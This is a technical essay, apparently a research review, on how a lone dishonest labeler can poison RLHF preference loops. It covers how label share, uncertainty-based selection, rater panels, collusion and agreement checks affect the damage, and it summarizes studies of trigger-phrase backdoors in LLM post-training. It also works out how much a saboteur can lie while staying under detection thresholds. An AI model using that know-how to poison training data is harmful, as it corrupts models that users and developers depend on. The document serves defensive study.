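R's share rises only if the developer uses the better method to buy fewer labels. If the developer still buys 200,000 labels and gets a better model instead, R's share stays at 0.1%.

A large saving in labels doesn't have to leave the system exposed, either. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels in their loop would match a billion offline. R's share of the labels would then be 1,000 times larger than in the offline run, but still only 0.02%. The number of honest labels that remain matters more than the number saved, and the number of honest labels that bear on R's topic matters most.

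R's share also depends on how much old data goes into each update, so a small weekly budget is much less risky when the update includes a large stock of older labels. Anthropic's early loop added about 4,400 comparisons a week to roughly 140,000 the company already had. If R had supplied 200 of one week's labels, they would have made up 4.5% of the new data but only 0.14% of the combined data.

The online version of the DeepMind loop has no such stock, because each update uses only the newest batch, so R's timing matters. With 20,000 labels there are about 313 updates, and if R's labels arrive evenly, about two batches in three contain one. But if R does all 200 in one sitting while nobody else is working, they fill three whole batches, and for three updates the reward model learns only from R. The loop limits how far each of these updates can move the models, and the next 64 honest labels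 start to reverse the change. Mixing labels from many people into every batch would remove the problem, and Cursor's very large batches do this automatically.

Some methods use far fewer human labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have a language model label the whole dataset. They train a reward model on those labels and look for comparisons whose labels don't fit its scores. They reverse the labels that fit worst and have people judge the next worst, then train the next reward model on the corrected data and repeat the cycle. On two datasets, this reached about the accuracy of full human labeling with 6% to 7% of the human work.

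If full labeling took 20,000 judgments, this method would need 1,200 to 1,400, and R's 200 would make up about 15% of the human judgments. R's share of all the labels would be much smaller, because a language model supplies most of them. But people judge the comparisons that the language model probably got wrong, so a false label from R may leave an error in place for the next round of training. Xu and colleagues treat the human labels as correct and don't test what happens when they aren't.

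### False labels where the model has learned least

A false label might do more damage where the reward model is uncertain, because there may be fewer honest labels to outweigh it. Suppose the reward model kept a running tally of votes on each kind of question. After four honest votes for blotting, one false vote would lower blotting's share from 100% to 80%. After 99 honest votes, it would lower the share only to 99%. A loop that prioritizes uncertain cases collects more of its labels on the kinds of question that have had few votes so far.

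*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) bases a defense on this fact. Its learner gives less weight to a comparison when earlier data reveals little about the features on which the two answers differ. The learner sets the weight before it sees the vote, so it discounts honest and false votes alike. The paper adapts the idea from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024), whose learner deliberately explores uncertain pairs and then discounts the votes it gets on them. Asghari and colleagues' learner also explores uncertain pairs, but gives every click full weight.

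Choosing from sixteen answers also gives R more chances to reward a rare one. Say the model recommends bleach in 1% of its answers about wool. If the loop showed labelers two answers at random, about 2% of the pairs would compare bleach with something else. With sixteen answers, the chance that at least one recommends bleach is about 15%. If the 100 networks disagree most about that answer, labelers will see it about seven times as often as under random choice. Hillel and colleagues point out that a user can't reward an answer the model hardly ever gives, and this could ease that problem for R. Honest labelers would also see bleach seven times as often, so R benefits only on questions that few of them judge.

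Some answers are also too rare to appear at all, because the loop picks each word fragment from the five most likely at that step.

Selection can hurt in another way if the chosen items are hard for people as well as for the reward model. Honest labelers then make more mistakes, and R needs fewer votes to beat them. If honest labelers are right with probability a, and R always votes for the worse answer, R wins with a share of the votes above

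(2a − 1) / (2a)

This is about 40% when honest labelers are right 84% of the time, but only 17% when they are right 60% of the time. But the harm is probably smaller in the second case, because when people can barely tell which answer is better, choosing the worse one usually does little harm.

Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, calls these two effects exposure and location. Exposure means that a learner that selects uncertain items collects more wrong labels, because people make more mistakes on them. Location means that the same number of wrong labels does more damage because of which items they fall on. R's labels are false on every item, so only location directly adds to the damage R does. Exposure helps R indirectly, because honest labelers make more mistakes and are less able to outvote R.

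An older experiment shows that an attacker can exploit the selection rule. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) studied a simple classifier that selected the items with the least certain predictions for labeling. The attacker planted items designed to look uncertain, and the classifier kept selecting them. Over ten trials, this made its predictions worse for the first 15 queries, even though every label was correct. A chatbot user who writes prompts could try something similar, but it wouldn't work on the DeepMind loop, which includes one question about every prompt and selects only the pair of answers. Asghari and colleagues suggest selecting prompts as future work, which would make this attack possible.

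It isn't clear that selection makes much difference to modern language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared uncertainty-based selection with random choice in online DPO, using equal numbers of labels, and found random choice hard to beat. If selected labels improve a model little more than random ones, false labels among them probably do little extra damage. The DeepMind team did get a large improvement from its selection method, so the answer may depend on how well a system measures its own uncertainty. None of these studies put a rogue labeler in a language model's feedback loop, so the idea that selection amplifies the damage is sound in theory but hasn't been tested directly.

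### Does an early error grow or fade?

This simple calculation leaves out most of what a real model does. Suppose labelers see two random answers about wool, and each vote between bleach and a safe method moves the model by the same amount toward the winner. When the model recommends bleach 1% of the time, about 2% of pairs contain one bleach answer and one safe answer. When it recommends bleach 10% of the time, 18% do. So if R's early votes raise bleach from 1% to 10% of answers, R gets about nine times as many chances to vote for it.

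The honest labelers get nine times as many chances to vote against bleach. If they judge the same mix of questions as R does, R still needs about 40% of the votes on wool to make bleach more common, whatever its current rate. Carry-over speeds up whichever side is already winning, so it helps the honest labelers on a topic many of them label but helps R on one that only R cares about. R could also gain an advantage by noticing the early success and moving more of the 200 labels to wool.

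Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on carry-over in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, where they poisoned several training stages in a row. They first trained Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models of the same size or smaller on example answers, some of which complied with harmful requests when the prompt ended in a trigger sentence. They then trained the models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, using either DPO or a reward model with reinforcement learning. In some runs they also reversed the labels on comparisons that contained the trigger.

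Clean preference training almost completely suppressed the backdoor. Altering 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples was enough to make the models comply with more than 90% of triggered requests after the first stage. After clean DPO or reinforcement learning, they complied with almost none. This supports the idea that later honest labels can correct an early error, and here the honest comparisons didn't need to contain the trigger.

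But the early poison made the later attack more effective. In tests on the smallest model, reversing 1.5% of the DPO comparisons, with no earlier poison, produced harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered requests. Altering 0.5% of the refusal examples and then reversing 1% of the comparisons raised that to 100%. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. An budget of 0.5% is about 22 refusal examples but roughly 210 comparisons, so the split attack altered fewer examples than the equal percentages suggest.

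With a reward model, the two kinds of poison depended on each other even more. Neither the early poisoned examples nor the reversed comparisons had much effect alone, but together they revived the backdoor in the larger models. When the researchers put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned examples and the reward model, reversing 5% of the reward model's comparisons no longer revived the backdoor.

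These stages only roughly approximate rounds of a live loop. The attacker wrote harmful answers in the first stage, which a labeler can't do, and the comparisons came from a fixed dataset instead of the newly trained model. The results still suggest that a rogue who returns in later rounds is more dangerous than one who leaves, because honest training may hide an early effect without removing it.

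Live loops also differ in how far honest labels can offset R's earlier ones. In the online DeepMind version, a click directly affects one update of the reward model, and any later honest clicks work against its effect. Retraining from scratch on all the data discards what the old model's parameters had learned, but it reuses R's early labels every time, along with everyone else's comparisons of the old model's answers.

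*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) keeps recent interactions in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly while the model is in use. With one training algorithm, keeping interactions longer improved performance up to 25 updates, but training became unstable beyond that. Another algorithm worked with 50. The rewards came from an automatic checker, so the experiments didn't test bad labelers. If people had given the rewards, a false one could have kept affecting the model for dozens of updates after the person who gave it had stopped, but so could an honest one.

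As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put one bad labeler into a language model's feedback loop and followed the model over several rounds. Hao and Duan simulated many rounds with dishonest labelers, but drew the opinions and the correct answers at random. There is therefore no direct evidence that a rogue labeler's influence compounds over rounds, or that honest labelers will correct the damage.

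### How much loss the theory allows

In theory, an attacker can take over a learner that trains on live feedback. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study a learner that compares each new behavior with a fixed reference and uses the votes to estimate a reward. The attacker leaves votes on a target behavior unchanged and replaces votes on any other behavior with ones that make it look worthless. This makes the target look like the best option, and the researchers prove that the learner very probably ends up close to it.

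They tested the attack on a simulated agent in an 11-by-11 grid. Moving right earned the highest average reward, 0.8, and moving down earned the lowest, 0.2. Under attack, the agent learned to move down everywhere. Carry-over also made the attack easier over time. Once the agent mostly moved down, it tried fewer alternatives, so the attacker had fewer votes to falsify.

But this attacker intercepts every comparison before it reaches the learner and can change any of them, which no single labeler can do. In the running example, 99% of the votes come from other people, and R can't change them. The theorem is more relevant to a hacked server or a dishonest data vendor.

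Yang and colleagues also propose a defense for cases where the attacker can change only a limited number of votes on each item. It worked in the grid, but under conditions that strongly favored the defense. The settings they report imply about 8 trillion votes per item, of which the attacker could change fewer than one in a million.

Ni and Lai study something closer to R's position. In each of K rounds, the learner receives one vote, and an attacker can reverse at most C of the K votes. They measure regret, which is the total shortfall over all the rounds compared with always behaving in the best way. The learner observes how its environment responds, and rewards are weighted sums of d features. If the developer cares about average outcomes, then without constants and logarithms the regret is at most about

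(d / slope) × (√K + C)

where the slope is the smallest rate at which a larger gap in reward changes the chance of winning a vote. The √K part is the cost of learning from noisy votes, and it remains even if everyone is honest. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, also get a square root for a deployed loop with honest feedback. The C part is the extra cost of the reversed votes.

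The two terms are equal when C is the square root of K. For 20,000 comparisons, that is about 141 reversed votes, or 0.7% of the total. If R always picks the worse answer, about 168 of R's 200 votes differ from an honest labeler's, which is just above that threshold. If R clicks at random, about 100 differ, which is below it.

With 200,000 comparisons, the bound's two parts are equal at about 447 reversed votes, far more than R can cast. Cutting the budget to a tenth therefore makes a full-time saboteur's effect the larger part of the bound instead of the smaller. If developers care most about bad outcomes and judge the model by the worst fifth of its results, the threshold for 20,000 comparisons falls to about 63 reversed votes.

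These figures compare two parts of an upper bound. They don't measure harm, and a model doesn't suddenly change at the 142nd false label. The formula also omits constants that could move that threshold a long way in either direction. For a model with 4,096 features, the bound is more than 5 million, but the worst possible error in every round would add up to only 40,000, so the bound guarantees nothing for a model of that size.

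However, Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for a related problem in which the learner picks pairs and receives votes, so the C part isn't just a product of loose mathematics. Whatever method the developer uses, there is some case where C reversed votes cause regret that grows in proportion to C. Their attacker sees each pair and the honest vote before deciding whether to reverse it, and can save the reversals for the rounds where they do the most damage. R, by contrast, doesn't see the other labelers' votes and can falsify only R's own.

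The developer also has to guess how many false votes to prepare for. In Di and colleagues' method, preparing for about √K false votes raises the guaranteed limit on regret by at most a constant factor over ordinary learning. Preparing for many more raises the limit further, even when every labeler is honest. If there are more false votes than the developer planned for, the limit no longer holds, and regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

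Dividing the bound by K gives the average loss per round. R's part becomes C/K, the share of all votes that R reversed, which rises from 0.08% with 200,000 comparisons to 0.8% with 20,000. This fits the view that R's influence depends on R's share, but a tiny loss on every answer and a serious loss on the few answers about wool can produce the same average.

Ni and Lai also ran simulations with 6,000 votes, of which the attacker reversed up to 80, just above the square root of 6,000. The task had only two reward features and nine possible strategies. They compared protected learners with an unprotected one that assumed every vote was honest. With 80 reversed votes, the unprotected learner's estimate of its own uncertainty was wrong in every trial. Yet it could end up with less regret than the protected learners, which allowed for a wider range of possible rewards and so spent more rounds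 exploring strategies that turned out to be worse.

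## Do several raters per item cancel the rogue?

Saboteurs like R exist. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for various AI companies who either clicks at random or purposely picks the worst answer. The contractor doubts that this makes much difference, because hundreds of other people are rating answers too.

In the running example, though, nobody else judges R's items. A developer could add redundancy by paying several labelers to judge each comparison and keeping the answer most of them choose. *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems* (Tarable, Nordio and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the usual practice on crowdsourcing sites, where low pay and dull work lead to many mistakes.

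### When R's vote decides

When R is on a panel with two honest labelers, the other two outvote R if they agree, and R's vote decides the label if they disagree. Two honest labelers disagree with probability 1 − a, where a is the agreement rate, so R decides 27% of these panels. The cause of the disagreement doesn't change this figure, because a already measures how often they disagree.

On a panel of five, R decides only when the four honest labelers split two against two. They can do that in six ways, each with probability p²(1 − p)², where p is the chance that an honest labeler is right. If their errors are independent, 2p(1 − p) equals 1 − a, so the chance of an even split is

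6p²(1 − p)² = 1.5(1 − a)²

which is 11% when a is 0.73.

### The same labels on fewer items

These figures favor panels but don't account for panels covering fewer items with the same number of labels. With 20,000 labels, the developer can have 20,000 items judged once or about 6,667 judged three times. R casts 200 votes either way, but with three raters per item, those votes reach 3% of the items instead of 1%.

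The comparison below is a calculation from the running example, not a published result. It assumes the developer assigns items at random, honest errors are independent, and R always picks the worse answer. R's damage is the share of items that get a wrong label because R took an honest labeler's place.

1. With one label per item, R judges 1% of the items. An honest labeler would have got 84% of those right, so the damage is 1% × 0.84, or 0.84% of all items.
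2. With panels of three, R sits on 3% of the panels. R changes the result only if the other two split (27%) and an honest third labeler would have voted correctly (84%). The damage is 3% × 0.27 × 0.84, or 0.68%.
3. Dividing the second figure by the first leaves 3(1 − a), which is 0.81.

So panels of three reduce R's damage by about a fifth, far less than one might expect from the 27%. For panels of five the ratio is 5 × 1.5(1 − a)² = 7.5(1 − a)², or 0.55. Some projects use larger panels. *HPSv3* (2025), a study of image preferences, had 9 to 19 experts score each image. Nine labelers per comparison would reduce R's damage to 0.21 of the single-label level, but 20,000 labels would then cover only 2,222 items.

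The ratios are the same if R clicks at random, because random clicking reduces the harm by the same proportion under both designs. But they change quickly with the agreement rate. When a is below two-thirds, 3(1 − a) is greater than 1, and panels of three make R's damage worse. Panels of five break even at an agreement rate of about 63%.

Panels reduce honest mistakes more, from 16% of items to 7% with three labelers and 3% with five. But a model can also average out honest mistakes by learning from more items. In the theoretical comparison in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), cleaning every item by majority vote takes slightly more labels in total than labeling each item once. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) prove in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that labeling many examples once is the better use of a fixed budget if the workers are good enough.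 A developer who worries only about honest mistakes may therefore have little reason to pay for panels.

### Agreement rates in real datasets

Published agreement rates fall on both sides of two-thirds, and several recent ones are low. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of AI models' social skills, panels of three labelers chose among four labels. They were unanimous on 39.2% of items, split two to one on 52.5%, and gave three different labels on 8.3%. All three pairs of labelers agree in a unanimous panel, and one of the three agrees in a two-to-one split, so on average two labelers agreed about 56.7% of the time.

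Labelers who compared reconstructions of scientific figures for *ReFigBench* (2026) agreed on 59.1% of 154 pairs. Experts who compared research ideas for *Ideation Arena* (2026) agreed 56.8% of the time. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzes MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot answers, and finds that the two experts on each item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Agreement on video comparisons in *WorldJen* (2026) was 66.9%, almost exactly the break-even point.

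Labelers agree more often when the question has a clearer answer. Labelers for *TripScore* (2025) agreed on 71.7% of judgments about travel plans. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people agreed 95% of the time on which of two captions fitted its image better.

The last two columns give R's damage as a multiple of the damage under single labeling.

| Source of the agreement rate | Agreement | Panels of three | Panels of five |
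|---|---|---|---|
| *SocialArena* | 56.7% | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| *ReFigBench* | 59.1% | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Jha, experts on MultiPref | 49.9% | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| *Ideation Arena* | 56.8% | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| *WorldJen* | 66.9% | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | 95% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| *TripScore* | 71.7% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| InstructGPT's training labelers | 72.6% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
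| Anthropic's researchers and workers | 63% | 1.11 | 1.03 |

The worst figures in the table are probably too pessimistic. The formulas assume only two choices, but most of the low rates come from studies that allowed ties or other extra labels. A rater who answers "tie" disagrees with one who answers "A", but doesn't prefer B.

Still, there may be a limit to how often people can agree. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own judgments after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Different people would probably not agree much more often than that on the same material.

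Much higher figures usually describe data that has already been filtered. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, three to five people judged each comparison. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed best and dropped the item if even those were far apart. They report a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.89 out of 1 for the remaining data. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), similar filtering raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. Neither filtered figure belongs in the formula, because it requires the rate of disagreement before filtering.

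### Errors that honest labelers share

The formula for five raters and the damage ratios also assume that honest raters err independently. *TripScore* offers a small check on this assumption. It estimates an individual accuracy of about 84% from the 71.7%, then predicts how often all three labelers would agree if their errors were independent. The prediction closely matches the observed 59%.

Comparing several raters' answers on the same item can't reveal a mistake they all make. Jha compared MultiPref's experts with its ordinary crowd workers on 2,885 items where each group was unanimous. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. Hiring more people from either group wouldn't have exposed the difference.

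Honest errors also don't always scatter evenly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that labelers' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If honest mistakes already lean the way R wants, R depends less on chance.

### Facts and matters of taste

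The 73% could also mean that honest labelers agree perfectly on 46% of items and split evenly on the rest. R then loses every panel vote on the first group and does no damage there. On the second group the agreement rate is 50%, so 3(1 − a) is 1.5. Panels of three would therefore protect the items that have a right answer but give R 50% more influence on matters of taste.

Real disagreements look more like this second version than like random slips. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that labelers disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these disagreements, most came from taste or vague prompts, and answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. A rogue who wants longer answers would therefore find many honest panels already split over length.

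Majority voting also hides how close the vote was, because a two-to-one panel produces the same label as a unanimous one. If R breaks a tie between two honest labelers, the reward model trains on R's choice as if all three had agreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, a reward model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning on average, on MultiPref pairs where labelers largely agreed. A model trained on every individual vote gave its preferred answer a 67% chance on those pairs.

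Training on the individual votes would avoid this. R would again supply 1% of the labels and have about the same effect as under single labeling. For a developer whose labelers agree less than two-thirds of the time, training on individual votes is better than taking a majority vote.

### Nobody controls an item alone

Panels can do more against a rogue who concentrates on one subject than the average damage suggests. Suppose R writes 200 prompts about wool stains, nobody else asks about wool, and R alone judges the answers. The worse answer wins all 200 comparisons.

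Suppose the developer sends each wool item to two more labelers, chosen at random. R then has a third of the votes on wool, less than the roughly 40% R needs to win a topic. The better answer wins whenever both honest labelers choose it, which happens 70% of the time (0.84²). With four extra labelers, it wins 88% of the time. Adding two labelers per item takes 400 more judgments, a 2% increase in the budget, if the developer can tell which items need them.

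This works only if honest labelers know something about the subject. If their agreement rate is below about 59%, R wins most of these panels. Labelers who have never heard of the wag, the made-up animal, would have to guess where it lives, and R would win 75% of the time.

Redundancy is useful even if the other raters don't outvote the rogue, because a developer can compare labelers with each other only if they have judged some of the same items.

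### Extra raters only where they help

A developer can use fewer labels by starting with two labelers per item and calling in a third only when the two disagree. The result is always the same as with a full panel, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. At a = 0.73, this takes an average of 2.27 labels per item instead of 3, so 20,000 labels cover about 8,800 items. R's damage stays at 0.81.

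Sending each disputed item to three new labelers and accepting their majority works better still. Under the same assumptions, this takes about 2.81 labels per item, reduces R's damage to 0.63, and leaves honest labelers with an error rate of 4.5%. A fixed panel of three is worse on all three measures. R can waste some money, because R's first votes start a dispute 84% of the time instead of 27%, but this adds only about 240 labels.

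Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, study this kind of scheme in theory. Earlier work had shown that if all tasks are equally hard, choosing assignments as the votes come in barely improves how the necessary budget grows as the developer demands fewer errors. Khetan and Oh let difficulty vary and find a significant gain. They measure the clarity of a task by

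λ = (2q − 1)²

where q is the share of perfectly reliable workers who would choose one particular answer. A task with a 90–10 split has a λ of 0.64, and one with a 60–40 split has a λ of 0.04. The number of votes needed to find the majority grows roughly as 1/λ, so the second task needs about 16 times as many.

That may be worth the money for image labels, but a 60–40 split on chatbot answers often means that the choice hardly matters, and a sensible developer would stop and record a tie. Extra votes are probably more useful on the comparisons that most affect training. A developer could find these with the ranking that Pathmanathan and colleagues used to choose which labels to reverse, then buy second opinions on the top-ranked items.

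Some projects discard disputed items instead. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had three people label each item and discarded 15% for conflicting preferences. This keeps out many false labels, but it also lets R delete true ones. HelpSteer3-Preference used a scale from −3 to 3 and dropped an item if its three closest judgments differed by more than 2 points. If only three people judge an item, and two honest labelers say 2 while R says −3, the item is dropped. With five labelers, the procedure would normally ignore R as the outlier.

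### Two votes on the same panel

A panel of three raters gives no protection if two of them work together. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) listed collusion as the weakness of majority voting. According to *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013), colluders do best by agreeing on one false result, because the system accepts whatever most workers report. When there are only two answers to choose from, colluders can coordinate through a rule such as "always pick the longer one", without discussing each item.

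Several of the raters on an item may be the same person. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes sybil attacks, in which one person runs many accounts that submit matching answers, so the system may reject honest workers for disagreeing with them.

If ten of the 100 labelers in the running example conspire and the developer assigns items at random, two or more of them share a panel about 2.6% of the time. This raises their combined damage to 0.95 times what they would do under single labeling, compared with 0.81 times for a lone rogue. With twenty conspirators the ratio is 1.09, so they do more damage with panels than without them.

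Conspirators can do much more damage if they can choose their items. Two accounts with 200 votes between them could decide the labels of 100 of the 6,667 items, and do about 1.7 times as much damage as they would under single labeling. Tarable and colleagues note that some crowdsourcing platforms assign tasks first-come, first-served, which would make this easy. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) recommends random assignment partly because it disrupts such plans. Developers can also cap the number of tasks per worker and give each worker only one vote per task, but those limits apply to accounts, and one person can have several.

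Labelers can also vote as a bloc without meaning to. Cox reports that contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for having AI do their work, and one contractor said it happened all the time. If two people on a panel use the same chatbot, they will often agree, and the developer may take their agreement as a sign of quality.

### Why private conversations usually have one rater

Panels suit paid work much better than ordinary chats, where the only judge is usually the person who asked the question. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites from Arena, a service where users prompt two unnamed models and vote for the better result. Each comparison has one user's vote, which serves as the correct answer. Even research datasets seldom have many people label the same item. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues,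 2025) collected 233,319 comparisons, but only about 2,600 sets of answers had ten or more labelers.

One obstacle is that a second person may not know what the user wanted. A stranger can judge whether a tip about wool is safe, but not whether a letter to the user's sister has the right tone.

Adding raters also raises a privacy problem, because each one is another stranger reading the user's conversation. OpenAI has contractors rate real ChatGPT conversations, and *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that these can contain sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) points to a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company collecting the data has a duty to tell users.

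A developer could get second opinions only on ratings that look suspicious. The ratings in the attack by Hillel and colleagues would be good candidates, because the prompts are odd and repetitive and contain nothing personal.

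## Can agreement checks and test questions find the rogue?

Outvoting R on one item doesn't stop R from lying on the next. If the developer could identify R as the rogue, it could throw out all 200 of R's labels and stop buying more. Crowdsourcing companies have long searched for bad workers, mostly to catch people who click at random to finish sooner. A saboteur is harder to catch because they can choose which items to lie about.

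### Questions with known answers

A test question is an ordinary-looking item whose answer the developer already knows. If honest labelers get 95% of test questions right, someone who always lies gets 95% wrong, so a single question usually exposes them.

Good test questions are hard to find for chatbot answers, because honest people often disagree about which answer is better. To find some, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a reward model to pick the comparisons where its predictions are most confident, and suggest that experts then remove the doubtful ones. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model matched the human label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

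Test questions also have to look like the rest of the work. Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people and compared ordinary-looking test questions with ones that contained an instruction, such as to select the first option. For each kind, they compared the accuracy on other items of people who got every test question right and people who missed at least one. The gap was larger with ordinary-looking questions, so those were a better measure of how carefully someone worked.

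Adding test questions helps less if labelers earn a bonus for passing. If a labeler's effort stayed the same, wrong verdicts would quickly become rarer as questions were added. But a labeler who wants the bonus for as little work as possible responds to a more accurate test by easing off until they are just above the pass mark, where the verdict is still uncertain. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the verdict then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the variance by a little more than half.

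Workers can also learn to recognize test questions. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) describes an attack in which a group of workers exploits the small size of the test set. In the running example, each ordinary comparison goes to one labeler, so any item that two labelers have both seen must be a test question. If the developer has 50 test questions and gives each labeler 20 of them, two labelers who compare notes will find about eight in common. Ten labelers who pool their lists can each recognize about 99% of their own test questions. Sending ordinary items to several people makes this harder, though test questions would still turn up far more often than ordinary items.

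R may not need to recognize test questions to pass them. They have clear answers, so someone who lies only on close calls, or only about wool, will answer most of them honestly.

Some developers mark the test questions and use them to train workers. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* found that testing both at the start and regularly afterward sustained quality significantly better than doing either alone. Marked questions should help careless or confused workers, but a saboteur could behave well whenever the mark appears.

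### Cheating for money

Most documented cheating among paid AI labelers seems to be about money. Liu and colleagues quote an online post by a worker on Outlier, a site that pays people to train AI, who complained that others tried to scam the system and then protested when they lost their accounts. In a more recent case, reported by Cox in September 2026, OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for having AI do their work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors were auditing them for this.

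A labeler who pastes the work into a chatbot wants the same pay for less effort and has no reason to make the model worse. Test questions are a poor way to catch such a labeler, especially if an AI chose them. Comparisons that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too, so the cheating labeler may well outscore an honest but tired one.

Evidence of deliberate sabotage is much thinner. One contractor told Cox, a reporter, about sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose, but that admission doesn't show that any check works. OODA Loop's *How a lone hacker shredded the myth of crowdsourcing* (2016) describes an older case from outside AI, in a contest to piece together shredded documents. One person attacked a team's crowdsourced effort for no more than a couple of hours in total, and the lasting harm was that honest contributors left and new ones stopped arriving. A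 developer who wrongly accuses honest labelers could drive them away too, so false alarms matter as well as missed saboteurs.

### How many shared items it takes to notice a liar

A developer can also compare labelers who have judged the same item. In the running example, honest labelers agree with each other 73% of the time. If R always reports the opposite of what R thinks, R agrees with an honest labeler only 27% of the time.

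Suppose the developer looks at six shared items and flags anyone who has agreed on two or fewer. This catches R about 80% of the time and wrongly flags an honest labeler about 5% of the time. For larger numbers of items, the following formula gives a good approximation with the same 80% and 5%:

n = ((1.645 × √(a(1 − a)) + 0.84 × √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b))²

Here n is the number of shared items, a is the honest agreement rate and b is the liar's. The table applies this to the running example, with exact probabilities for the labeler who always lies. These are calculations, not published results.

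| Share of items on which R lies | R's agreement with honest labelers | Shared items needed to test R alone | Shared items needed when screening 100 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 6 | 20 |
| 50%, the same as clicking at random | 50% | 25 | 70 |
| 20% | 64% | 150 | 410 |
| 5% | 71% | 2,300 | 6,400 |

The number of items needed rises steeply because it roughly quadruples each time the rate of lying halves. The last column is higher because the developer has to make each test about 100 times stricter to keep the chance of accusing even one of the 99 honest labelers at about 5%. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest people would flag about five of them.

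R supplies only 200 labels in total. Even if a second person judges all 200 items, R can lie on about 17% of them, or 35 items, before a 5% test has an 80% chance of catching R. With the stricter test, R can lie on 29%, or about 57.

Clear test questions can expose a rogue labeler with far fewer items than ordinary comparisons. If honest labelers get 95% of the test questions right, it takes about 180 of them, rather than 2,300 shared items, to notice someone who lies on 5%. But this works only if R lies on test questions as often as on everything else.

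Detection still limits what R can achieve. To overturn the honest vote on wool stains, R earlier had to spend all 200 labels on wool and lie every time, and that much lying shows up within 6 to 20 shared items. A rogue who lies on only 5% of 200 items has ten lies to spend. At the same rate of about 40% of the votes, ten lies can overturn about 14 honest labels, compared with 294 for the full 200. A cautious rogue can therefore stay hidden, but can win only on topics that hardly anyone else has judged. (A secret trigger phrase, which no honest labels oppose, is an exception.)

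A developer who knew which topics to check could do better by measuring agreement on each one separately. Testing all 100 labelers on each of 50 topics would take 5,000 tests. That many tests require a very strict standard, but about 30 shared items on wool would be enough to expose someone who always lies about wool. This method would still miss the rogue with ten lies and anyone whose lies followed a pattern that the developer's list of topics didn't capture.

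### Estimating answers and error rates together

Counting agreements is flawed because each disagreement between R and another labeler counts against both of them. A labeler who happens to share many items with R therefore looks worse than one who doesn't.

The standard remedy is a model that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every item has a true answer and that each labeler has fixed error rates, which can differ with the true answer. For example, a labeler who always clicks the left-hand answer is wrong only when the right-hand one is better. The model also assumes that, for any given true answer, labelers make mistakes independently of one another.

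Nobody knows the true answers or the error rates at the start, so the method estimates each from the other in turn. Suppose each person has a single error rate, and Ana, Ben and R judge the same ten comparisons. Ana and Ben agree on the first eight, and R votes against them each time. Ana and Ben disagree on the last two, and R sides with Ana on the ninth and Ben on the tenth.

1. The developer starts with a majority vote. Ana and Ben win the first eight items, Ana and R win the ninth, and Ben and R win the tenth. By this standard Ana and Ben are each right on 90% of the items and R on 20%.
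2. Each vote now gets a weight of ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). This is 2.2 for Ana and for Ben, and −1.4 for R. The negative weight means that a vote from R counts as evidence for the other answer.
3. On the ninth item, Ana's and Ben's votes cancel, and R's vote for Ana's answer counts against it. Ben's answer now has an 80% chance of being right. On the tenth item, Ana's answer does.
4. The developer uses these new probabilities to estimate everyone's accuracy again. Ana and Ben stay at about 90%, and R drops from 20% to about 4%.

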